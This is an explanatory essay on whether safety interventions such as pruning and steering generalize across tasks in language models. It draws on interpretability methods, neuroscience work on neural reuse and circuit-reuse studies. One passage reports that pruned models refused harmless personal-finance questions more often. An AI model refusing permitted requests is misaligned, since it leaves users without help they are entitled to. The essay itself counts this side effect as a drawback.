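# Do safety interventions generalize when they target circuitry shared across tasks?

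## Circuits, interventions and what it means for them to generalize

A safety intervention is a change to a language model made so that it does something harmful less often. Researchers and developers design the change on a limited set of examples, then need to know how it affects the model's other behavior. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that a model relies on when it writes malware, and set them to zero. The altered model also produced less harmful output when asked for hate speech. In their main experiments, which used a wider mix of harmful requests, they also tested the altered models on mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite a model to repeat popular misconceptions.

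A drop in hate speech is good news because it shows that the change reached a case it wasn't designed on, whereas a drop in mathematics performance is damage. Lying is harder to classify. The closest Orgad and colleagues came to testing it was TruthfulQA, which is not a close test because a model can repeat a misconception without any deceit. If a proper test found that the altered model lied less, the result could be predictable or a lucky accident, depending on whether the model uses any of the same machinery to produce lies and malware.

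Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the inside of a network to try to work out which parts cause which behavior. If an intervention generalizes to new cases because they rely on the same parts, then measuring which parts two behaviors share might let researchers predict how far the intervention will generalize, and what damage it will do, before deploying it.

### The parts of a transformer

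Almost all current chatbots run on a neural-network design called the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. That list is the residual stream. It passes through the model's layers in turn, and each layer adds something to it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

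The stream is the sum of contributions from different parts of the model, so a researcher can split it into what each part added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this property central to the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

The attention output comes from several heads. Each head carries information from one token's position to another's, so that the verb in "the keys on the table are" can depend on "keys". The other half of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Roughly speaking, it transforms the information there, and it often retrieves facts. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

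The weights are the entries of these matrices, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the values that the heads, neurons and stream take for a particular input, so they change with the prompt.

A component is any part of a model that someone can intervene on: a head, a neuron, a weight, or a direction. A direction is a vector in activation space along which some concept varies. A circuit is the set of components that cause a given behavior on a given task.

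### Finding the components behind a task

The most direct method is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the output of one MLP with the saved Louvre value and let the run continue. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that MLP carries information about the landmark. Researchers usually measure the shift by the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, and they repeat the procedure for each component they want to test.

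Which components patching finds depends on the other prompt. If the patched activations come from the same sentence in Italian, the method picks out components that carry the language instead of the landmark. It misses components that handle what the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each asking which country the person leads. Patching finds the components that handle the difference between the two people, but not the ones that determine that the answer should be a country. Two tasks that appear to have separate circuits may therefore share components that patching left out of both.

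Patching one component at a time is slow, and a large model has millions of neurons. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects together from the gradient, that is, from how sharply the answer would change if each activation moved a little. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use it in this form:

score of a neuron = (activation on the original input − activation on the alternative input) × gradient of the answer metric with respect to that activation

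Their example is grammatical agreement. "The keys on the table" takes "are", and "The key on the table" takes "is". Many neurons have different values for "keys" and "key", which makes the first term large, but many of them don't affect the verb, so the gradient is small and the score stays near zero. A neuron scores high only if its value differs between the two nouns and also affects the choice of verb.

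The shortcut assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change, which is often untrue. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real patching for connections between components. The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Most of the error may come from a few components, though. In GPT-2, a small, old model, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of it to four components. Han and colleagues note that the method still comes close to the best available on a standard benchmark for locating components, but they test its choices by direct intervention anyway. That seems right, since the scores are good for shortlisting components but too unreliable to replace direct tests.

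To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues take the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for each task, between about 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model, and compute the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 2,000 neurons with 200 in common have an overlap of 200/3,800, or about 5%. That is about 100 times the overlap expected by chance, since two random sets of 2,000 out of two million neurons would have only about two in common, or 0.05%.

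Neurons and heads are parts of the architecture, but researchers have to compute a direction, usually as a difference of means. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) does this for personality traits, using 200 pairs of sentences per trait. The sentences in each pair are as alike as possible, except that one shows a lot of the trait and the other shows little. The paper takes the residual stream at the last token of each sentence, subtracts the low value from the high one, averages the differences over all the pairs, and scales the result to length one. The same steps give a candidate direction for harmfulness if the pairs consist of harmful and harmless requests. It is only a candidate because the requests may also differ in some unintended way, and the average will include that difference too.

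Researchers check all of this by ablation, which means removing a component and seeing what stops working. They can set an activation to zero, set it to its average over a dataset, or replace it with its value from a different prompt. To ablate a direction, they can subtract the part of the residual stream that lies along it. Setting an activation to zero is the crudest method because the model may never produce a zero there in normal use, so a failure may be caused by the unusual value rather than the loss of the component's function.

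If the behavior breaks, the component was necessary for it but not necessarily sufficient. When Orgad and colleagues kept only the weights they had identified and zeroed all the others, the model collapsed, because writing malware also requires grammar and many other abilities that every task uses. The component may have contributed even if the behavior survives, because some heads act as backups and take over when the main head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

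### Ways of changing a model

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It adds a multiple of a direction to the activations at a chosen layer, so that new activation = old activation + β × direction. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a positive β pushes the model towards a trait, a negative β pushes it away, and a β of zero leaves the model unchanged.

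Pruning permanently sets chosen weights to zero. Orgad and colleagues choose them with a method closely related to attribution patching. They multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer, where a higher loss means that the model gives that answer a lower probability. If the product is negative, removing the weight should, to a first approximation, make the harmful answer less likely. They then rank the weights again by their importance for ordinary instructions, and do not prune any weight near the top of both lists.

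Fact editing aims to change a single fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. Researchers use patching to find an MLP that retrieves the fact, then rewrite its weights so that the model gives a different answer. Barez and colleagues warn that correctly locating a component and testing its causal role does not guarantee control over the behavior, partly because other components can compensate.

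Unlearning aims to remove a whole body of knowledge from a model. Developers choose a forget set, such as texts on dangerous virology, and a retain set, then adjust the weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. This is a different goal from stopping harmful answers. The pruned models in Orgad and colleagues' experiments could still explain why a request was harmful, and a little training on harmful examples largely restored the lost behavior, so the models must have kept much of the knowledge.

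Further training, or fine-tuning, is the least targeted of these methods. Developers supply examples of good answers, or pairs of better and worse ones, and the training algorithm adjusts whichever weights reduce the loss. Because developers don't choose which components change, fine-tuning can unintentionally alter components that other tasks use.

### Transfer and side effects

Transfer is the effect of an intervention on cases of the target behavior that its designers did not use when designing it. A side effect is its effect on any behavior or ability that they did not mean to change. Suppose an intervention designed on malware requests cuts compliance with those requests from 80% to 10%, cuts compliance with hate-speech requests from 80% to 30%, and lowers an arithmetic score from 90% to 88%. The transfer to hate speech is 50 percentage points, or about 70% of the effect on malware.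 The side effect on arithmetic is a drop of two percentage points.

Transfer and side effects need to be measured together. An intervention that turns every output into gibberish transfers perfectly, because it stops malware, hate speech and all other harm, and one that does nothing has no side effects. Both quantities also tend to grow with the strength of the intervention, so a comparison at a single strength is misleading. Orgad and colleagues therefore prune more and more weights and plot the fall in harmful output against accuracy on trivia questions. If harm falls steeply while accuracy barely changes, the behavior has high separability.

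Whether a change counts as transfer or as a side effect depends on the intervention's stated target. Less lying is a welcome side effect if the target is compliance with harmful requests, but it is transfer if the target is misbehavior in general. The pruned models also refused harmless questions about personal finance more often. A developer who wanted fewer harmful answers has to count that as a drawback, even if it comes from the same caution that made the intervention work.

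### How many tasks use the same components

One hypothesis is that a safety behavior such as refusal uses general-purpose components that ordinary tasks also depend on. Neuroscientists have a similar idea about the brain, called neural reuse. If the hypothesis holds for language models, an intervention designed using malware requests could well affect how a model handles hate speech and even lying, but it would probably also make the model worse at arithmetic. The rival hypothesis is that each case uses task-specific components. The malware intervention would then affect neither arithmetic nor how the model handles hate speech.

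Under these hypotheses, an intervention that transfers more widely also does more damage to ordinary tasks, so a general fix with few side effects is unlikely. However, some components may fall in between. The model would use these behavior-wide components across the cases of one safety behavior, such as all types of harmful answer, but hardly at all for ordinary tasks. An intervention on them could transfer widely and do little damage.

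Orgad and colleagues report that, in one model, the weights they identified for malware overlapped substantially with those for physical harm and hardly at all with those for trivia questions. Their method may partly explain the low overlap with trivia, since it excludes weights that matter for ordinary instructions before the comparison, but this does not explain why the harm types overlap with each other.

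A real behavior probably uses components that are shared across tasks to every degree. To write malware, a model needs grammar, which is general-purpose. It may also need something common to all harmful answers, and it needs knowledge of computer systems, which it wouldn't need to write hate speech. How an intervention generalizes depends on which of these components it affects.

### Superposition

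Counting shared neurons can be misleading because two tasks can use the same neuron without sharing any computation. Many neurons fire on things with no evident connection. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest an explanation, which is that a network can store more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction almost at right angles to the others instead of its own neuron. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them, but they interfered slightly, so that activity in one feature looked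 like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm because rare features are seldom active at the same time.

Suppose that the directions for plural nouns and for threats both have a component on the same neuron. Setting that neuron to zero would impair both grammar and the handling of threats, even though neither task uses anything that the other computes. So neither shared neurons nor side effects prove that two tasks share a computation. Steering along one of the directions is gentler but can still affect the other task. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.1, a push of 10 units along one changes the reading along the other by 1.

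Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and a neuron that seems to have several unrelated jobs may have only one. The essay on polysemanticity describes a network that multiplies x by y by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. One of its neurons fires when x is large and also when y is large, so it appears to have two jobs, but it has the single job of tracking their sum, which the observer had no name for. Two safety tasks could likewise share a neuron because they share a computation. One way to check is to copy the neuron's value from a run on one task into a run on the other. If the neuron does the same job in both, the answer should change in the way we would predict from that job.

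## Shared circuitry in the brain

In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca claimed that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech. Neuroscientists have argued ever since about whether the part of it named after him, Broca's area, is specialized for language or does something more general that language also needs. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, concluded that it contains both regions specialized for language and regions with a more general role.

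Most of the modern evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks typically two or three millimeters wide. Researchers usually scan people during a task and during a control task, then subtract the control measurements from the task measurements. If the task is to read words and the control is to look at meaningless symbols, the subtraction should cancel the activity that comes from seeing and leave what comes from reading. Like activation patching, this subtraction misses whatever the two conditions have in common.

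### Neural reuse

In *Neural reuse*, Anderson (2010) proposed that the brain routinely reuses existing circuits for new purposes, often while they continue to serve the old ones. He reasoned that during evolution, adapting an existing circuit should often be easier than growing a new one, so a typical region should end up serving many kinds of task. Newer abilities should also draw on more widely scattered regions than older ones, because more circuits were available when they evolved, and the useful ones needn't have been next to each other.

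Anderson distinguishes a brain region's working from its uses. Its working is the one fairly simple operation it contributes to every task it takes part in, and a use is the purpose that operation serves in a particular task. His example is a circuit that helps people both sense which finger is which and represent numbers. Anderson and a colleague suggested that its working might be ordered storage, a row of slots that can hold values, since both tasks could use one. That is a guess, but the evidence that the two tasks share a circuit is stronger than a brain scan alone would provide. When surgeons electrically stimulated a site in the left angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, patients had trouble both calculating and telling their fingers apart. Magnetic stimulation of the same region through the skull disrupted healthy adults' finger awareness and their ability to compare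 numbers.

To find out how common such sharing is, Anderson pooled 1,469 fMRI experiments from eleven domains, including vision, attention, emotion, language, mathematics and the execution of actions. When he divided the cortex into 66 regions, each was active in about nine of the eleven domains on average. He then divided it into 998 much smaller regions, of which 968 were active in at least one experiment. About 92% of those 968 were active in two or more domains, and they were active in 4.3 domains on average.

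A count like this can overstate how many domains a region serves, because one experiment is enough to add a domain to its total. *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain* (Anderson and Penner-Wilger, 2013) reports a stricter measure, which scores a region 0 if it is active in only one domain and 1 if it is equally active in all eleven. The average was 0.70 for 78 large regions and 0.52 for 595 small ones. So the typical region is more active in some domains than in others, but it is far from dedicated to one.

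The prediction about newer abilities also did fairly well. The regions activated by language were more scattered than those of any other domain Anderson compared, and significantly more so than those of vision, action or attention. He also expected older regions to have more uses than newer ones, but the evidence for this is weak. Since nobody agrees on which parts of the cortex are oldest, he assumed that age increases towards the back of the brain, which he called an oversimplification. The correlation between a region's position and the number of domains that activate it was −0.31, so position accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

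### Recycling and modules

Reading and arithmetic are too recent for evolution to have built circuits for them. Stanislas Dehaene's theory of neuronal recycling holds that each child learns such abilities by adapting a brain region that already does something similar and can still change. Dehaene and a colleague point out that the region that recognizes written words lies in about the same place in readers of different languages and scripts, which suggests that the brain's existing organization limits where reading can develop.

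Recycling can interfere with a region's earlier function. *From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021) describes a study of people with different levels of literacy. In people who could not read, faces produced similar activity on both sides of the lower temporal lobe. In readers, the response was stronger on the right, and reading had encroached further on the face-sensitive areas on the left in those who read better. Anderson's theory concerns evolution and Dehaene's concerns a single lifetime, but this example illustrates that they also differ on whether the region itself changes. In Anderson's theory, a region keeps working the same way when it gains a new use, whereas in recycling, learning may alter the region, so the old and new uses can compete for it.

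Both theories conflict with the idea that the brain consists of separate modules, though how much depends on how "module" is defined. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined it as a specialized system that handles one kind of input and has little access to information elsewhere in the mind. Ptak and colleagues note that Fodor required a module to have some basis in the brain, but not its own patch of cortex. Anderson's data count against the stronger claim that each module has a small, dedicated region. Anderson considers it an open question whether abilities can be functionally independent when their circuits overlap.

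The philosopher Peter Carruthers had compared the mind to a hi-fi system, whose owner can replace the tape deck without touching the radio even though both play through the same speakers. Anderson replied that the brain is more like a boom box, in which the radio and the tape player share chips and transistors, so changing a chip to improve one may well alter the other. In a commentary published with Anderson's article, Ritchie and Carruthers answered that two modules can share parts and still be separable, because damage to a part that only one of them uses will affect only that module. They added that two modules could share every part and differ only in how those parts are connected.

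They are right about any given pair of abilities. But Anderson replies that damage which spares ability B will often impair abilities C and D, since the damaged part has other uses. If he is right, someone who wants to change only one ability can't rely on checking a single comparison task.

### The multiple-demand network

Some brain regions seem to be far more general than others. The neuroscientist John Duncan noticed that very different tasks activate much the same parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, provided that the tasks are demanding. He called these regions the multiple-demand system and proposed that they control thought by breaking a problem into steps and focusing on what each step requires. Fedorenko (2014), in *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, lists the regions, which include strips along the outer surface of the frontal lobe, parts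 of the insula and anterior cingulate, and the area around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. Other researchers call much the same set of regions the cognitive control network or the task-positive network.

According to *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients*, the system does little during habitual tasks and becomes active when a problem is new or a habitual response has to change. This would explain why such different tasks activate it. *Fusion and Fission of Cognitive Functions in the Human Parietal Cortex* found that attention, calculation, judgments about meaning, judgments about speech sounds and decisions about tools overlapped in the upper parietal lobe. These tasks share little subject matter, but all take deliberate effort.

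Early evidence for the system came largely from comparing activity averaged across groups of people. Averaging can exaggerate overlap because brains differ in shape and in where each region lies. Suppose that everyone has a language region beside a memory region, but the border is a centimeter further forward in some people than in others. The two regions will appear to overlap in the average, even though they don't overlap in any one person.

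Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher avoided this problem in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (2013) by analyzing each person separately. They used seven tasks, each with a harder and an easier condition. The tasks included adding numbers, remembering locations, remembering verbal material, and suppressing a misleading response, as in the Stroop test, where people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. They used one task to find the responsive voxels in each person, then measured how the same voxels responded to the other tasks. The voxels were more active in the harder condition across a wide range of tasks, so the overlap was not just a product of averaging across people.

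In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) later mapped the system more precisely in 449 people. They divided each person's cortex into areas using several kinds of MRI measurement, then looked for areas that responded in all three of their task comparisons. They found a core of ten areas in each hemisphere, out of 180 in the map they used.

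If the core is that small, Anderson's averages combine two kinds of region. A few regions take part in almost any difficult task, so they would appear in nearly every domain of a database in which the main task is usually harder than its control. Others may have only a few uses, or just one. The average of nine domains per large region doesn't show how many regions of each kind there are.

### The language network and double dissociation

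The language network consists mainly of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond when people understand sentences. *Commentary on "The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension"* (Caplan, 2014) summarizes Fedorenko's case that this network is stable across people, time and languages, and between reading and listening, and that it is anatomically separate from the multiple-demand system. But the two can be very close together. In Broca's area, Fedorenko and colleagues found subregions that responded quite specifically to language, surrounded by others that responded to many kinds of task.

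A study of nine people, *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially*, found a similar arrangement nearby. Participants saw a series of items and judged whether each matched an earlier one, in easier and harder versions of the task. In the region linked to control, activity rose sharply with difficulty whether the items were letters, faces, scenes or words. The neighboring language region showed no significant rise for any of them, including words. Nine people are too few to establish that the language region doesn't respond to difficulty at all, but the difference between the two regions was very large (t = 13.3).

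Scans can show that two regions respond to different things, but researchers study people with brain damage to find out whether abilities depend on those regions. Woolgar and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage within frontal and parietal cortex*, tested 80 patients with damage confined to limited areas of the cortex. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as working out the rule behind a series of shapes. Patients had lost more fluid intelligence when more of their damage fell within the frontal and parietal regions that such problems activate, most of which belong to the multiple-demand system. Damage elsewhere did not predict the loss.

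The language network also has regions in the frontal lobe, and people might reason partly in words, so some of the loss could have come from damage to the language network. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested this in *Fluid intelligence is supported by the multiple-demand system not the language system* (2018), again with 80 patients. They used scans of healthy people to map how likely each brain location was to belong to each network, then weighted the volume of each patient's lesion by these probabilities. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage to the language network did not. Only damage to the language network predicted a loss of verbal fluency, measured by how many words a patient could produce in a limited time.

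This is a double dissociation, so at least some of what each ability needs must differ. The first result alone, that damage to the multiple-demand network affects fluid intelligence more than fluency, could arise because reasoning puzzles are harder and any brain damage affects them first. But then damage anywhere would affect fluid intelligence more than fluency, and the second result shows that it doesn't.

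The abilities could still share some circuitry, since both sets of patients had to understand instructions, keep their attention on the test and give an answer. Anderson also cites simulations in which damage to a system without modules still produced specific deficits, and he warns that double dissociations don't reveal a brain's architecture by themselves. Here, though, scans independently placed the two networks in different locations, which makes it less likely that the patients' deficits arose in a system without modules.

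### What overlap can hide

Analyzing people one at a time removes the blurring that comes from combining data across brains, but each voxel still contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Each of Anderson's 998 small regions covers about 1.5 square centimeters of cortex, so two tasks could activate the same region without using any of the same neurons.

Jungé and Dennett, who also commented on Anderson's article, suggested that a region may contain many neurons that could all do the same job, and that different groups of them become committed to different tasks as a person develops. The region would then serve many tasks even though each neuron served only one. Ritchie and Carruthers likewise suggested that the neurons of separate modules might be intermingled too finely for fMRI to distinguish the modules.

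When Anderson switched from large brain regions to small ones, the average number of domains per region fell from nine to about four. Some of that fall must come from having less data per region, so we can't extrapolate from it to conclude that single neurons would have one domain each. His analysis had 10,701 activations, or about 160 for each large region and only 11 for each small one. A region with 11 activations is unlikely to appear in nine domains, even if it serves that many.

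In his reply, Anderson conceded that the scans were compatible with separate populations of neurons, but he thought other evidence made this unlikely. If circuits could easily take on any job, the parts of each new ability should have evolved close together to save on wiring, yet language is widely scattered. He also pointed to tasks that interfere with each other, as they should if they compete for the same circuit. In one experiment, people pressed a button to confirm that a sentence made sense. When the sentence was about moving something towards them, they took longer if they had to reach away from themselves to press the button. Morey and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in many laboratories and did not find the effect. The stimulation studies on fingers and numbers are stronger evidence, although a magnetic pulse or an electrode also affects many neurons at once.

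Klein, another commentator on the article, proposed a test that might detect shared neurons at a finer scale than a voxel. Neurons tend to respond less if they have recently been active, so if doing task A weakens a region's response to task B, the same neurons may be serving both. In part of the left temporal lobe in bilingual people, words in one language reduced the response to related words in the other, which suggests that the two languages share neurons there. Anderson doubted that the test would work as well for whole tasks, because practicing A might make B easier, which could also weaken the response.

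In some invertebrate circuits, the same neurons produce different behaviors at different times, as Katz's commentary describes. Nobody can yet record from every neuron in a human brain to see how common this is in people, but researchers looking for counterparts of these networks in language models can measure every unit.

Even if the same neurons are active in two tasks, one of the tasks may not need them. Klein pointed out that the fMRI signal seems to reflect a region's input more than its output. A region could therefore appear active because other regions send it signals, while inhibition prevents it from having any effect. For example, reading the word "kick" activates parts of the motor cortex. People may use motor circuits to understand the word, or activity may merely spread from language regions to motor regions after people have understood it.

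Anderson accepted this point and said that scans need to be backed by evidence from methods such as magnetic stimulation, which can show whether disrupting a region disrupts the task. He had that evidence for some cases of sharing, but not for most of the thousands of activations in his database. His counts are best read as possible cases of tasks depending on the same tissue.

Results from damage and stimulation can also be hard to interpret. Ptak and colleagues note that a lesion can change activity in distant regions, so a patient may lose an ability because a healthy region no longer receives its usual input. The brain can also compensate for damage. *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* suggests that people may use the multiple-demand system for language when the language network is damaged, and *Domain-general subregions of the medial prefrontal cortex contribute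 to recovery of language* links general-purpose regions to recovery after a stroke. A region damaged by a stroke may therefore have been important for speech even if the patient speaks fairly well a year later. Researchers face the same difficulty when they ablate part of a language model, because backup heads can compensate for the missing part.

Lesion studies can also mislead when they divide the brain too coarsely. Before Woolgar and colleagues' work, researchers who compared patients with frontal damage to patients with damage further back had reached conflicting conclusions about fluid intelligence. The relevant regions cover only parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, so each group included some patients with damage to those regions and some without.

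### The same region in different roles

Two tasks that depend on the same neurons may still use them differently. Anderson's theory predicts that they often will, because what a region contributes to a task depends on the other regions it works with. Anderson and Penner-Wilger tested this with 1,127 experiments from ten domains. For each domain, they drew a network of the active regions and linked two regions if they were active together more often than chance would predict.

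They then compared the networks in pairs, using Dice's coefficient:

overlap = 2 × number of shared items / (items in the first network + items in the second)

The average overlap between domains was 0.60 for regions and 0.09 for links. On the Jaccard index, which is stricter, these would be roughly 43% and 5%. Random networks of the same size had average overlaps of 0.50 for regions and 0.14 for links, so most of the overlap in regions would be expected by chance in networks this large. The result for links is more surprising. Different domains had even fewer links in common than random networks did, which suggests that they use many of the same regions but combine them differently. These links are only correlations in activity, so they don't establish that one region sends anything to another.

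The multiple-demand system, though general, may not treat every task alike either. In *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025) examined patterns of activity across voxels, which can differ even when the overall level of activity is the same. They found that the coding of a rule, such as "press left for this, right for that", differed depending on whether people applied it to something they saw or something they heard. This suggests that the system does not store rules in a purely abstract form. A disruption aimed at the pattern for visual rules might therefore leave the auditory ones intact, whereas removing the whole region would affect both.

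## Shared circuitry in language models

Early circuit studies each explained one narrow task. Critics objected that a model might handle every task in its own way, so a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* by comparing how GPT-2 Medium handles two tasks that look quite different.

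The first task is indirect-object identification, in which the model reads text like "Matthew and Robert were at school. Robert gave a ring to" and should continue with "Matthew". In the second, Colored Objects, the model reads a list of three objects, each with a color, and has to give the color of one of them.

Other researchers had already worked out how a smaller GPT-2 does the name task, and Merullo and colleagues found much the same circuit in their larger model. Some attention heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to direct later heads, called mover heads, away from the repeated name. Mover heads raise the score of whichever name they attend to, so the model predicts "Matthew". A negative mover head also attends to "Robert" and lowers its score.

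In Colored Objects, the repeated word is the object, such as "pencil", which appears in the list and again in the question. The same kinds of head detect the repetition as in the name task, and many of the same mover heads copy the answer. In between, three "content gatherer" heads collect information about the object being asked about and direct the mover heads towards its color. When Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of the 32 heads (78%) appeared in both sets, four only in the name task and three only in Colored Objects. By contrast, the known circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year shares essentially no heads with the one for names.

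GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of Colored Objects questions correctly, though it always picks one of the three colors in the list. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were also active in this task but spread their attention over all the colors. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

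This intervention required knowing the right answer, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model. Part of the gain was guaranteed, because the negative mover head lowers the score of anything it attends to. The inhibition heads are more interesting because they work mainly through other heads. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the name circuit. These inhibition heads were counted as unshared in the 78% figure, even though they could do the same job in both tasks.

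*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) reports similar evidence from another small model, Pythia-410M. The researchers gave it strings of symbols with varying numbers of Bs and Cs, and looked for the heads through which the counts affected its preference between "yes" and "no". They then gave it sixteen short reports, for example that an item was open or closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating eight heads chosen using only the symbol strings cut accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads in the same layers. But both tasks have "yes" or "no" answers, so some of these heads may handle the answer rather than the evidence.

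### Forty-six tasks in larger models

We can't learn how a large model is organized from a few tasks in small models. Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. To find out whether these models divide up their work as the brain does, they sorted the tasks into four domains that each depend on a different network in the human brain.

Eight of the tasks test language, mostly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic, and predicting what a short program will print. Nine test knowledge of the physical world, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine test social understanding, such as how someone feels after winning a competition. The sorting is partly guesswork because many of these exact tasks have never been studied with brain scans.

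Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues ran attribution patching on these pairs, then compared the tasks by the Jaccard overlap of their top 0.1% of neurons.

If the top ten neurons for addition and the top ten for multiplication have four in common, the two sets together contain 16 different neurons. The overlap is therefore 4/16, or 25%, even though each task shares 40% of its neurons with the other. With only one neuron in common, the overlap would be 1/19, or about 5%.

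The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since the sets are the same size, a task shares roughly 23% of its top neurons with another task in its domain and 6% with a task outside it. Most of a task's top neurons therefore differ from those of a typical task in the same domain. The overlap between domains is still about 60 times what would be expected by chance.

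The pattern held in all six models. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups using only their overlaps, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by intervening on the top neurons for one task while the model did a different task. They replaced each neuron's value with its value from the other prompt in the pair. For example, if neurons chosen for multiplication also matter for subtraction, giving them their values from "130 − 129 =" should make the model more likely to answer 1 to "132 − 129 =". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. These averages don't show whether the overlap between two particular tasks predicts how an intervention will generalize.

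| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

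The results for language and formal reasoning amount to a double dissociation like the one in patients with brain damage. In an example from open-ended writing, Han and colleagues asked a model about a rubber band left in a hot car. The model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes when they set its language neurons to zero, and it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong when they did the same to its physical-reasoning neurons.

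Formal reasoning has the most tasks and makes up about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, so it dominates the averages. If each domain counted equally, the same-domain loss would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, which is relevant to safety because it includes moral judgment. The loss within that domain was not significantly larger than the loss outside it (p = 0.07).

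The ablation method also makes the effects look large. Giving a neuron its value from the other prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas pruning only removes the neuron's contribution. In one of the models, Han and colleagues instead set the activations to zero or to their average. The loss within formal reasoning shrank from 33 points to between 6 and 8, and the loss within physical reasoning from 15 to between 2 and 4. Ablating the neurons chosen for each domain now caused an average loss of less than a point in the other domains, so the domains still looked separate.

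The gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap also depends on how many neurons are counted. Overlap was 5.4 times higher within domains than between them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times higher for the top 5%. At the 5% level, tasks from different domains had an overlap of 10.2%, compared with about 2.6% expected by chance, so the lower-ranked neurons probably include many that serve several domains. Ablating the top 5% in one model lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and 17 points outside it.

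### Similar reasoning or similar prompts

Tasks in the same domain tend to be worded similarly. Physical tasks involve objects and materials, and social tasks involve people and feelings, so the overlap in circuitry might reflect the subject matter instead of the reasoning.

Han and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which captures some of the meaning of such words but can't do the reasoning. On language tasks, it got both prompts in a pair right 77% of the time. On the other three domains, it scored at most 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. Its overlap was still 2.7 times higher within domains than between them, but most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6, which was only borderline significant.

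This makes it unlikely that the prompts or the method alone created the four domains in the large models. It doesn't rule out an effect of subject matter, because a model as small as GPT-2 may also represent subject matter less distinctly.

They also measured the similarity of the prompts directly, in four ways. The most successful used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a sentence's meaning. Sorting the tasks by this measure recovered the domains about half as well as sorting by shared neurons (0.39 against 0.78).

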